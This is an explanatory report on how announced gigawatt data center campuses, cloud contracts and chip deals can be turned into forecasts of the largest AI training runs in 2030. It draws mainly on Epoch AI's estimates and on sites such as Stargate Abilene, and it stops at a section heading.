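# Announced gigawatt campuses and chip deals in forecasts of 2030 AI training compute

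## From an announced gigawatt to training FLOP

Developers train large AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. A training run is one continuous use of these chips to train one model, and the usual measure of its size is training FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training FLOP for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros).

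AI chips need a lot of electricity, and companies now state the size of their data centers in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the demand of a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). During 2025, Meta (Hyperion, Prometheus), Amazon with Anthropic (Project Rainier), xAI (Colossus 2) and OpenAI (Stargate) announced or enlarged plans for campuses of a gigawatt or more, and OpenAI announced chip deals of 6 to 10 GW each with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a single 10 GW campus (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026).

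Anyone forecasting the largest training run possible in 2030 has to convert these tens of gigawatts into FLOP. Converting electrical power to chips and chips to operations is arithmetic, but the forecaster also has to judge how much of the announced power will exist by then. That judgement depends a good deal on the type of announcement.

### Kinds and stages of announcement

A campus announcement covers one or more neighbouring data center buildings with a common chip owner or operator. For example, OpenAI's flagship Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, has a headline capacity of about 1.2 GW. The developer Crusoe built it, and the cloud company Oracle owns the chips. In a cloud contract, a cloud company agrees to supply an AI developer with computing capacity, often from several sites. Oracle and OpenAI announced one in July 2025 for up to 4.5 GW across several American locations, according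 to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). A chip supply deal is between a chipmaker and a buyer, who count the chips by the power they will draw and need not name a building.

The gigawatt figure in any of these announcements is headline capacity, regardless of what backs it, and the same gigawatt can appear in all of them. For example, the developer Vantage owns Shackelford, a second Stargate site 20 km from Abilene. Oracle will own the chips there, OpenAI will use them, and Nvidia will probably make them, so four companies have reason to announce the same buildings, and adding their figures together would double count the capacity.

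Headline capacity passes through several stages before anyone can train a model on it. It is announced when the parties state a plan that does not yet bind them, such as a letter of intent. Nvidia and OpenAI signed one in September 2025 for at least 10 GW. Capacity is contracted once leases and supply agreements bind the parties, under construction once land clearing begins, and operational when the chips have power and are ready for use. Installation and commissioning take time after the building is finished, so for Shackelford, Epoch AI adds six months to the construction dates in Texas building filings.

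A single site can be at several of these stages at once. In March 2026 Abilene had two buildings operating and six under construction, while Oracle and OpenAI dropped a further 600 MW expansion whose lease they had never finalised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). Companies' own terms are looser. In January 2025 OpenAI committed to "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and in April 2026 it wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that mark. Yet OpenAI's total computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 GW, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Secured gigawatts are headline capacity, and a forecaster who converts them to training FLOP as if they were operational will be wrong by a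 large factor, even before accounting for the technical uncertainties.

### From power to chips

For capacity that exists, or that a forecaster assumes will exist, the conversion is a product of factors:

Training FLOP = (facility power ÷ peak PUE) × H100e per watt of IT power × 1.979e15 operations per second × utilization × run length in seconds × share of the chips given to the run

Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power is the part available to the computing hardware. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power divided by IT power at full load. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its data center database, uses defaults of 1.2 for hyperscalers (large cloud operators such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. The higher figure averages two outside estimates, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute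 for data centers of 30 MW and above and 1.35 from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for sites with Nvidia chips. Across the 99 sites in the database, Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50% above IT power, so a forecaster who confuses the two starts with an error of that size.

These are all peak figures. In its study of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak, so anyone working backward from electricity consumption also needs to correct for this difference.

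IT power feeds more than the AI chips, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and connections, which raise the power per GPU by a factor of 1.53 in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Switches and management machines outside the servers add a factor of 1.14. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI calculates that each watt at the chip requires 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts at the site, so about 41% of the facility's power reaches the GPUs. Using a rounded multiplier of 2.5, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, not far above the combined headline capacity of OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

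The number of chips is the IT power divided by the chip's rated power and by the two inner overheads (1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 1.74). The first building at Abilene, for example, has 103 MW of IT power for roughly 50,000 GPUs. That is a little over 2 kW per GPU, of which the GPU itself accounts for about 1.2 kW.

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. One H100e is 1.979e15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is half the speed on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. As far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs mostly don't use it. Abilene's first building comes to 127,000 H100e, about 2.5 per GPU. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, but people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 GPUs, so reading them literally doubles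 the estimated compute.

Such estimates are more reliable for some sites than others. Epoch AI derives most of its IT power figures from satellite images of the cooling equipment, then infers the chip type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. It believes 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method has produced large errors, which its users caught. In one case, Epoch mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

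### From chips to a training run

Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 does about 2e15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1e15 with 16-bit numbers, so the same chips running for the same time yield half as many operations in the 16-bit count. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure in its database because it believes most frontier runs now use that format, but it uses the 16-bit figure in other estimates. Either convention is valid, but comparing a FLOP total in one with a total in the other gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

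No run reaches peak speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the fraction of peak operations that do useful work on the model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from text. They chose a range below Epoch AI's usual default because the companies they studied trained on H800s, which have the peak speed of an H100 but poorer memory and connections. H100e does not reflect that difference. This weakness of H100e is worse for inference, which means running finished models for users. A separate index, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* for November 2026, compares chips for inference by memory and communication as well as speed.

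Utilization falls further in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the score of each. Most of the chip time goes to generating the attempts. Denain and Wu put utilization in this phase at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about the true figure. As developers shift more of a run into reinforcement learning, the run's total FLOP will fall short of what one would expect from the chip count.

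Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but this growth has an economic limit because a developer who starts a run early is stuck with early chips and methods. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and that hardware and algorithms improve at a combined rate g but stay fixed once a run starts. A run of length T then yields effective compute proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year and the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

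Nearly all of the uncertainty about the optimal run length comes from the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the optimum is a full year, and at sixfold it is under six months. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of the calculation because developers can add new chips to a run in progress. Including them would shorten the optimum. On current trends, frontier runs reach the optimum around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. A forecast for 2030 should probably assume runs of no more than about nine months. In a study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected run length to grow only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because developers in a fast-moving field want short cycles. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, more or faster chips will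 have to supply that third for compute to keep growing at the same pace.

### Stargate Abilene as an example

Abilene is a good test of the formula because the evidence about it is unusually rich. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, as updated on November 1, 2026, estimates that the site has 824 MW of IT power, 1,019,000 H100e and 2.02e21 8-bit operations per second. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, and Epoch AI inferred from satellite images that the other two had opened. This example assumes that the run lasts 100 days, that utilization is 35% and, unrealistically, that every chip on the campus takes part.

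| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline (facility) power | | about 1.2 GW |
| IT power | ÷ 1.46 | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents | × 1,237 per MW | 1,019,000 |
| Peak 8-bit speed | × 1.979e15 | 2.02e21 operations per second |
| 100 days at peak speed | × 8.64e6 seconds | 1.7e28 |
| 35% utilization | × 0.35 | about 6e27 |
| The same run at 16-bit speed | × 0.5 | about 3e27 |

The result is 6 to 12 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for a little over 100 days. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* also gives a cluster size of 100,000 H100e. Abilene has ten times as many. If each did as much useful work as xAI's chips did, the campus would produce about 5e27 FLOP in the same time, inside the range in the table. The Grok 4 estimates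 imply a utilization of 57% at 16-bit speed or 29% at 8-bit speed, so the assumed 35% is below the first figure and above the second. These estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI attaches significant uncertainty to them.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. At 15% utilization, the 8-bit figure drops to 2.6e27 FLOP. If half the chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, it would be a little under 4e27. If OpenAI used the whole campus to train one model for the full 8.6 months, it would be 1.6e28.

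### Why a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of compute

Newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW of IT power and 3,623,000 H100e for the neighbouring site, or about 2,590 H100e per megawatt, against 1,240 at Abilene. The figure roughly doubles because Abilene has Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while Epoch AI expects Shackelford, whose buildings are due to open from August 2027 to November 2028, to hold the Rubin chips that follow. Within Shackelford, the projection rises from 2,200 H100e per megawatt in the first five buildings to about 3,000 in the last five, presumably because a later version of Rubin will be on sale by the time Oracle fills them.

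When a building receives its chips therefore matters about as much as its size. In a joint study, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimate that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% for a broader set. At those rates, a gigawatt would provide 2.5 to 3.8 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026. A campus that opens a year late provides no compute in that year but may open with better chips. A similar consideration figured in OpenAI's decision to drop the Abilene expansion. Power for it was about a year away, and by then Rubin chips would have been available in place of Blackwell.

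The same steps can produce a forecast for a large 2030 campus. With 5 GW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.3, the campus has 3.85 GW for IT. That would hold 4.8 million H100e at Abilene's density, or between 12 and 18 million after four years of efficiency gains. Running all of them for 300 days at 35% utilization gives between 2e29 and 3e29 FLOP. In its 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated about 2e29 FLOP for a 5 GW campus and a run of more than 300 days. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 16-bit numbers in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, at 1,700 W of facility power each. The agreement supports the arithmetic but is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, since both calculations use Epoch AI's efficiency trend and assume that the entire campus trains a single model for most of a year.

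### How much of a campus one run gets

That last assumption is usually false. The company that owns the chips is often a cloud provider, which can divide a campus among customers or move capacity between them. SpaceX, now the parent of xAI, rents out some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. When OpenAI gave up the expansion at Abilene, Meta looked into taking the space. These contracts are often secret, and Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use.

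A campus with one user still runs several kinds of work. Oracle's first two buildings at Abilene ran both training and inference for OpenAI. Across all its sites, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), and only a small part of the R&D compute goes into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, compared with 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These shares cover a whole year, but a forecaster needs the share of chips used at one time, which can be much higher. A single 100-day run on 35% of a company's research chips would use 9.6% of the year's R&D compute.

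Developers work this way because they need experiments to decide which ideas deserve a large run, and customers need answers around the clock. The big campuses also have far more compute than it took to train the models of a few years ago. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month. A company with more chips also doesn't always launch a larger run. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year.

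The best recent evidence on the share comes from Abilene. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs there in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At 2.5 H100e per GPU, that is about 250,000 H100e, a quarter of the finished campus but half of what Epoch AI counted as operational there in the summer of 2026. If the run lasted 100 days at 35% utilization, it came to about 1.5e27 operations at 8-bit speed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Eight buildings like Abilene's first would hold that many, but he did not promise all the GPUs to one model.

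A 2024 Epoch AI study's best guess was that the largest training run a company could mount would use 26% of American AI data center capacity. It assumed that the best-supplied developer would hold 33% of that capacity and put 80% of its holding into training when a big run began. A run on that scale would spread over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, so the share in the formula can exceed one. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that developers would keep training mostly at single sites for another two years, because the largest campuses were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs and links between distant sites add points of failure.

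## Forecasts from growth trends, with announcements as a check

A forecaster can extend the past growth of training compute, or of the power and chips behind it, to 2030. Or they can estimate how much power and how many chips the world could supply by then. Announced campuses then serve as a check on whether anyone plans to build at the forecast size. Most published estimates for 2030 work this way, although some also take one of their numbers from an announcement.

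### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. On that trend, the largest run would reach about 2e29 FLOP, which is as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow: power, chips, training data, and a "latency wall", meaning the minimum time that a model's sequential operations take however many chips run in parallel.

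| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW compared with Llama's 27 MW of installed capacity. Chips would be 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030 if efficiency improved 1.28-fold a year, and switching to 8-bit numbers would double that. Training for 3 times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together, these changes would reduce the power requirement 24-fold.

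To see whether one campus could supply that, Epoch AI looked at plans then under discussion, so here announcements did set numbers. The 1 GW end of the range came from Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. The 5 GW end came from press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were tentatively planning a campus for 2028 that could grow to 5 GW by 2030. That campus was called Stargate, a name OpenAI later gave to its present sites. Neither plan was firm, since two utilities were trying to hold Amazon to the 300 MW it already bought and the Stargate campus was a rumour.

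The range also had some support from the electricity industry. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for a 1 GW data center existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country, had about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centers and might reach 10 GW by 2030 if it grew at the rates its utilities expected. Epoch AI thought a training network on one local grid was unlikely to exceed that.

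A training run spread over several sites could draw on more than one grid. Epoch AI estimated total American data center capacity at about 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year, reaching 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would grow 8% a year, from 37 to 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. One run could use 26% of that, or 8 GW. Varying the growth rates and the starting capacity widened the estimate to 2 to 45 GW. Planned construction played a smaller part in this calculation. SemiAnalysis tracked expansions for 2024 and 2025 that would raise North American capacity by 32% a year if builders finished them on time, and Epoch AI treated growth of 10 to 30% a year as achievable.

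The 30 GW figure was too cautious. The AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would already need about that much power. Even if only half of them are in the United States, American AI data centers reached about half of the 2030 figure within about two years. The calculation gave AI only the power left over from other uses, and it assumed total growth well below what builders had already planned. Giving the announcements more weight would have improved this forecast.

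### Later extrapolations

In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast how much power the largest run would draw if past growth continued. They divided growth in training compute, 4- to 5-fold a year, by the improvement in energy efficiency and the growth in run length. The lowest and highest values for each give power growth of 2.4- to 3.6-fold a year. Their published range is lower, 2.2- to 2.9-fold, probably because they also used the measured growth in the power of training clusters, which was 2.2-fold. At the published rates, the largest run would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030 (10th to 90th percentile). Applying those rates to a run of 120 MW in mid-2025 gives a similar range, 4 to 14 GW by the end of 2029.

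Most of the range from 4 to 16 GW depends on what developers do once training runs stop getting longer. The forecast leaves open whether they would build clusters faster to keep compute on trend or let its growth slow. Epoch AI considered announcements only after the calculation, when it observed that the low end of the range was consistent with existing plans for multi-gigawatt data centers. It did not model whether utilities could supply the power, and it was unsure that growth toward the upper end was feasible.

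Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), studied hardware instead of training runs. They collected data on more than 500 systems, which they estimated to hold 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. The leading system's computing speed had grown 2.5-fold a year, while its power needs and cost had doubled every year. Epoch AI wrote in its summary of the work that if these trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

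The dataset includes planned sites, such as Meta's campus in Louisiana. Epoch AI estimated that campus's computing speed from its stated power and called the estimate very rough. But you can get the 9 GW figure without any planned sites. Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis, had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, and five yearly doublings from there give about 9 GW.

Compute for the largest training runs grew 4- to 5-fold a year, while the hardware grew 2.5-fold. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and developers probably also gave a larger share of their chips to a single run. Both sources of growth will eventually run out.

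Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, has the broadest scope of these forecasts. It assumes that recent growth continues unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Training compute had grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, so the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of the report, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the same work, gives a cost of more than $100 billion and training runs of about 1e29 FLOP. The 1e29 figure is half the 2024 estimate, but it depends heavily on the starting model. A thousandfold increase gives 1e29 FLOP from a model of 1e26 FLOP, but 5e29 from Grok 4.

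According to Epoch AI, announced plans agreed with these results. Developers' capital spending plans were in line with the projected investment, and companies were already planning clusters of the size the trend implied. Epoch AI thought electrical power was unlikely to hold back scaling before 2028, and that power constraints after that looked solvable.

The growth rates in *AI in 2030* can't all continue for long. Epoch AI expected the installed stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute of the largest training run. It thought this was possible because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the stock. But if run length stayed constant, fourfold annual growth in the largest run's compute would raise that share to about 40% in five years, and fivefold growth would require more than the entire stock. If run length grew 10 to 20% a year, the 40% would fall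 to between 16 and 25%, still a very large share for one model.

### Forecasting from chip production

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates how many chips manufacturers could make. It projects that each year chips would improve 1.35-fold and production would grow 1.65-fold. Together these would raise the world's stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

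Growth in production depended on two bottlenecks, advanced packaging (which joins processors to their memory) and high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had announced that it would expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat this plan, so he assumed capacity would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package. His result is almost the same as TSMC's announced figure.

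Dean then used companies' spending announcements to divide the chips among their owners. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it would buy servers, which came to $56 billion, or 2.4 million H100e. He did the same for Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI. If Microsoft had announced twice as much, its share of the chips would have risen, but the world total would have stayed the same, because he had already set it from packaging and memory supply. This is a sensible way to use announcements in a forecast, because companies together can't receive more chips than manufacturers produce, however much they announce.

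By the end of 2027, the leading developer would use 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute and about 10 GW of power. For illustration, Dean assumed this would be OpenAI, which had about 1.9 GW in use at the end of 2025 and would need to grow 2.3-fold a year to reach 10 GW. On the growth rates in *AI in 2030*, a single training run would take roughly the same share of the world's AI compute in 2030, so a leader with that share would have little left for experiments or customers.

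Dean's forecast stops at 2027. One reason not to extend its growth rate to 2030 is that he expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to slow production growth after 2027 from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, his projected output of 60 million H100e in 2027 would grow to about 290 million in 2030 with the slowdown, compared with more than 650 million without it.

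The forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts 20.2 million sold by then. Estimates of the current growth rate differ. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. The second rate is the better guide to 2030, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it.

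With a doubling every nine months, the 20 million H100e operating in March 2026 would become about 100 million by the end of 2027, as Dean forecast. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 news feature by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, uses the same doubling time and reaches 200 million by the end of 2028. If the stock grows faster, a single training run also needs a smaller share of it. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year and somewhat longer runs, fourfold annual growth in training compute would need 10 to 16% of the stock after five years.

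### How fast the largest site has grown

In 2026 Epoch AI used its database of individual data centers to measure growth in the largest single site. In June it found that the record for computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, from about 80,000 H100e to 760,000 by late May 2026. In September it found that the record for IT power had grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the trend for leading chips.

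Both rates are higher than those of Pilz and colleagues (2.5-fold a year for computing speed and 2-fold for power), but the new measurements are too imprecise to rule out the old ones. The power trend comes from six records, two of them set when Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record, and its 90% interval is 1.9- to 2.7-fold a year. That interval includes the 2.1-fold growth in *AI in 2030* and the lower half of the forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute. For compute, Epoch AI shifted its capacities and dates at random within their likely errors and got rates from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year.

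Small differences in the growth rate lead to very large differences in the forecast for 2030. The table starts from 946 MW of IT power in June 2026 and applies each rate for four years, with facility power at 1.3 times IT power.

| Growth a year | Basis | IT power, mid-2030 | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Sites that Epoch AI expects through 2028 | 5 GW | 6 GW |
| 2-fold | Pilz and colleagues | 15 GW | 20 GW |
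| 2.3-fold | Records since mid-2024 | 26 GW | 34 GW |
| 2.7-fold | Upper end of the interval | 50 GW | 65 GW |

At the measured rate, the largest campus in 2030 would have several times the current capacity of all the data centers in Northern Virginia. One site is unlikely to obtain that much power by then, so growth will probably slow before 2030. Even the older 2-fold rate would put the largest site at about 12 GW by early 2030, instead of the 9 GW originally forecast, because sites grew faster than expected between early 2025 and mid-2026. Delays would push any of these curves later, and would reduce 2030 capacity more if the curve is steep.

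There are some signs that growth will slow. Epoch AI expects five sites to set power records through 2028. The two due by early 2027 are roughly on trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts, and a line through the expected sites rises only 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. Its June projection for computing capacity also showed a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend around the start of 2028.

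The list of future sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The largest sites can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a campus that opens in late 2028 may have been empty land when Epoch AI compiled the list in September 2026.

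A single training run rarely uses a whole site, so these rates are only indirect evidence of training FLOP. A more direct comparison is GPT-6 Astra, whose 100,000 or more GPUs would need about 300 MW of facility power at Abilene's ratio of power to GPUs. If the largest run in 2025 used 120 MW, the forecast made with the Electric Power Research Institute implies 260 to 350 MW for the largest run in mid-2026. The largest run's power is therefore close to the forecast.

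GPT-6 Astra may be behind the trend in training compute. Its rough estimate of 1.5e27 FLOP is three times the figure for Grok 4, which came out a little over a year earlier, so growth was about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, the largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP in late 2031, compared with early 2030 at fourfold a year. But the estimate assumes a 100-day run, and a run twice as long would put GPT-6 Astra close to the trend.

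### Whether an announcement of the right size confirms a trend

Several of these forecasts arrive at a few gigawatts and treat that as feasible because companies have announced campuses of that size. How much the announcements support the forecasts depends on whether companies would have announced something different if the trend were about to break.

Announcements are probably not an independent check on growth trends, because developers plan with the same curves that forecasters extend. Satariano and colleagues describe belief in scaling laws, the idea that more compute and data reliably give better models, as the main driver of the construction boom. Google, which is building data centers, owns the laboratory that commissioned *AI in 2030*. A company that expects its rivals' training runs to grow fourfold a year has to plan a campus to match, and it can announce the campus long before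 it knows whether it will get the power, chips and money.

Such an announcement should change a forecast only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the trend holds to 2030. If it were going to hold, companies would almost certainly announce multi-gigawatt campuses, say with a probability of 95%. If it were going to fail in 2029 for lack of power, they might still do so with a probability of 80%. Seeing the announcements should then raise the forecaster's confidence only from 50% to 54%. Seeing a large campus open on time, with probabilities of 90% and 30% in the two cases, would raise it from 50% to 75%.

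The 2024 study has a version of this problem. Epoch AI calculated that a training run on trend would need 6 GW and took 5 GW as the most one campus could have. The 5 GW came from a plan by two companies that wanted to keep scaling, so it is not surprising that the numbers were close. Evidence from utilities was more independent and gave less support for 5 GW.

Announcements are evidence of willingness to pay, which the trends leave out. Epoch AI estimated only what was technically feasible and said that the outcome would depend on whether developers chose to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That was uncertain in 2024. Large capital spending plans and leases reduce the uncertainty, particularly when a company has already started to spend. Plans that fall short of the trend are more informative than plans that match it, because companies have strong reasons to keep up. The low figures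 for 2028 therefore deserve attention, even though the list behind them is incomplete.

Sites that exist or are under construction are even better evidence. New Carlisle, the largest site in November 2026, has about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, or a little over 1.2 GW of facility power. A campus at the low end of the 2024 range is therefore already operating, more than three years before 2030. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.7 GW of facility power when it is finished in 2028. Reaching 5 GW at a single campus in 2030 would then require growth of about 36% a year, slower than any of the rates in the table. OpenAI's 10 GW lease from August 2026 does not appear among the largest planned sites in the ranking, presumably because construction has not started, but the case for 5 GW doesn't depend on it.

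## Forecasts that add up named campuses

The ranking that leaves out OpenAI's 10 GW lease comes from Epoch AI's AI Data Centers database, which contains estimates of the power and chips at individual sites on successive dates. A forecast based on this database starts from construction that outsiders can see. It doesn't assume that past growth will continue, but it can only count sites that someone has already found.

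### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and sometimes by chance. It found new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at Amazon's campus in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

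The cooling units also give an estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much hardware the building can run. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

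The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how an operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

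The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans outside, so Epoch AI has to estimate their power from chip counts and permits. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit that lists the number and size of its generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, although at the largest sites it is increasingly often much lower. When several sources exist, Epoch AI compares them. For Abilene, it had six, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

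Converting power to chips is less certain because Epoch AI usually has to infer the chips from the owner's recent purchases. For example, it assumes that a Google site opening in early 2026 has a mix of Google's two latest chips. A wrong assumption about chips can matter more than an error in power. According to the database's change log, *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had decided that the site held a mixture of older and newer chips instead of one type.

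Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 16, 2026, it covered an estimated 44% across 86 sites, and by December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The 99 sites listed in late November had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller data centers, since Epoch AI looks for the largest ones first and has trouble finding those below 100 MW. The list is therefore a better guide to the largest possible training run than to the world's total compute.

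### How the projected dates are made

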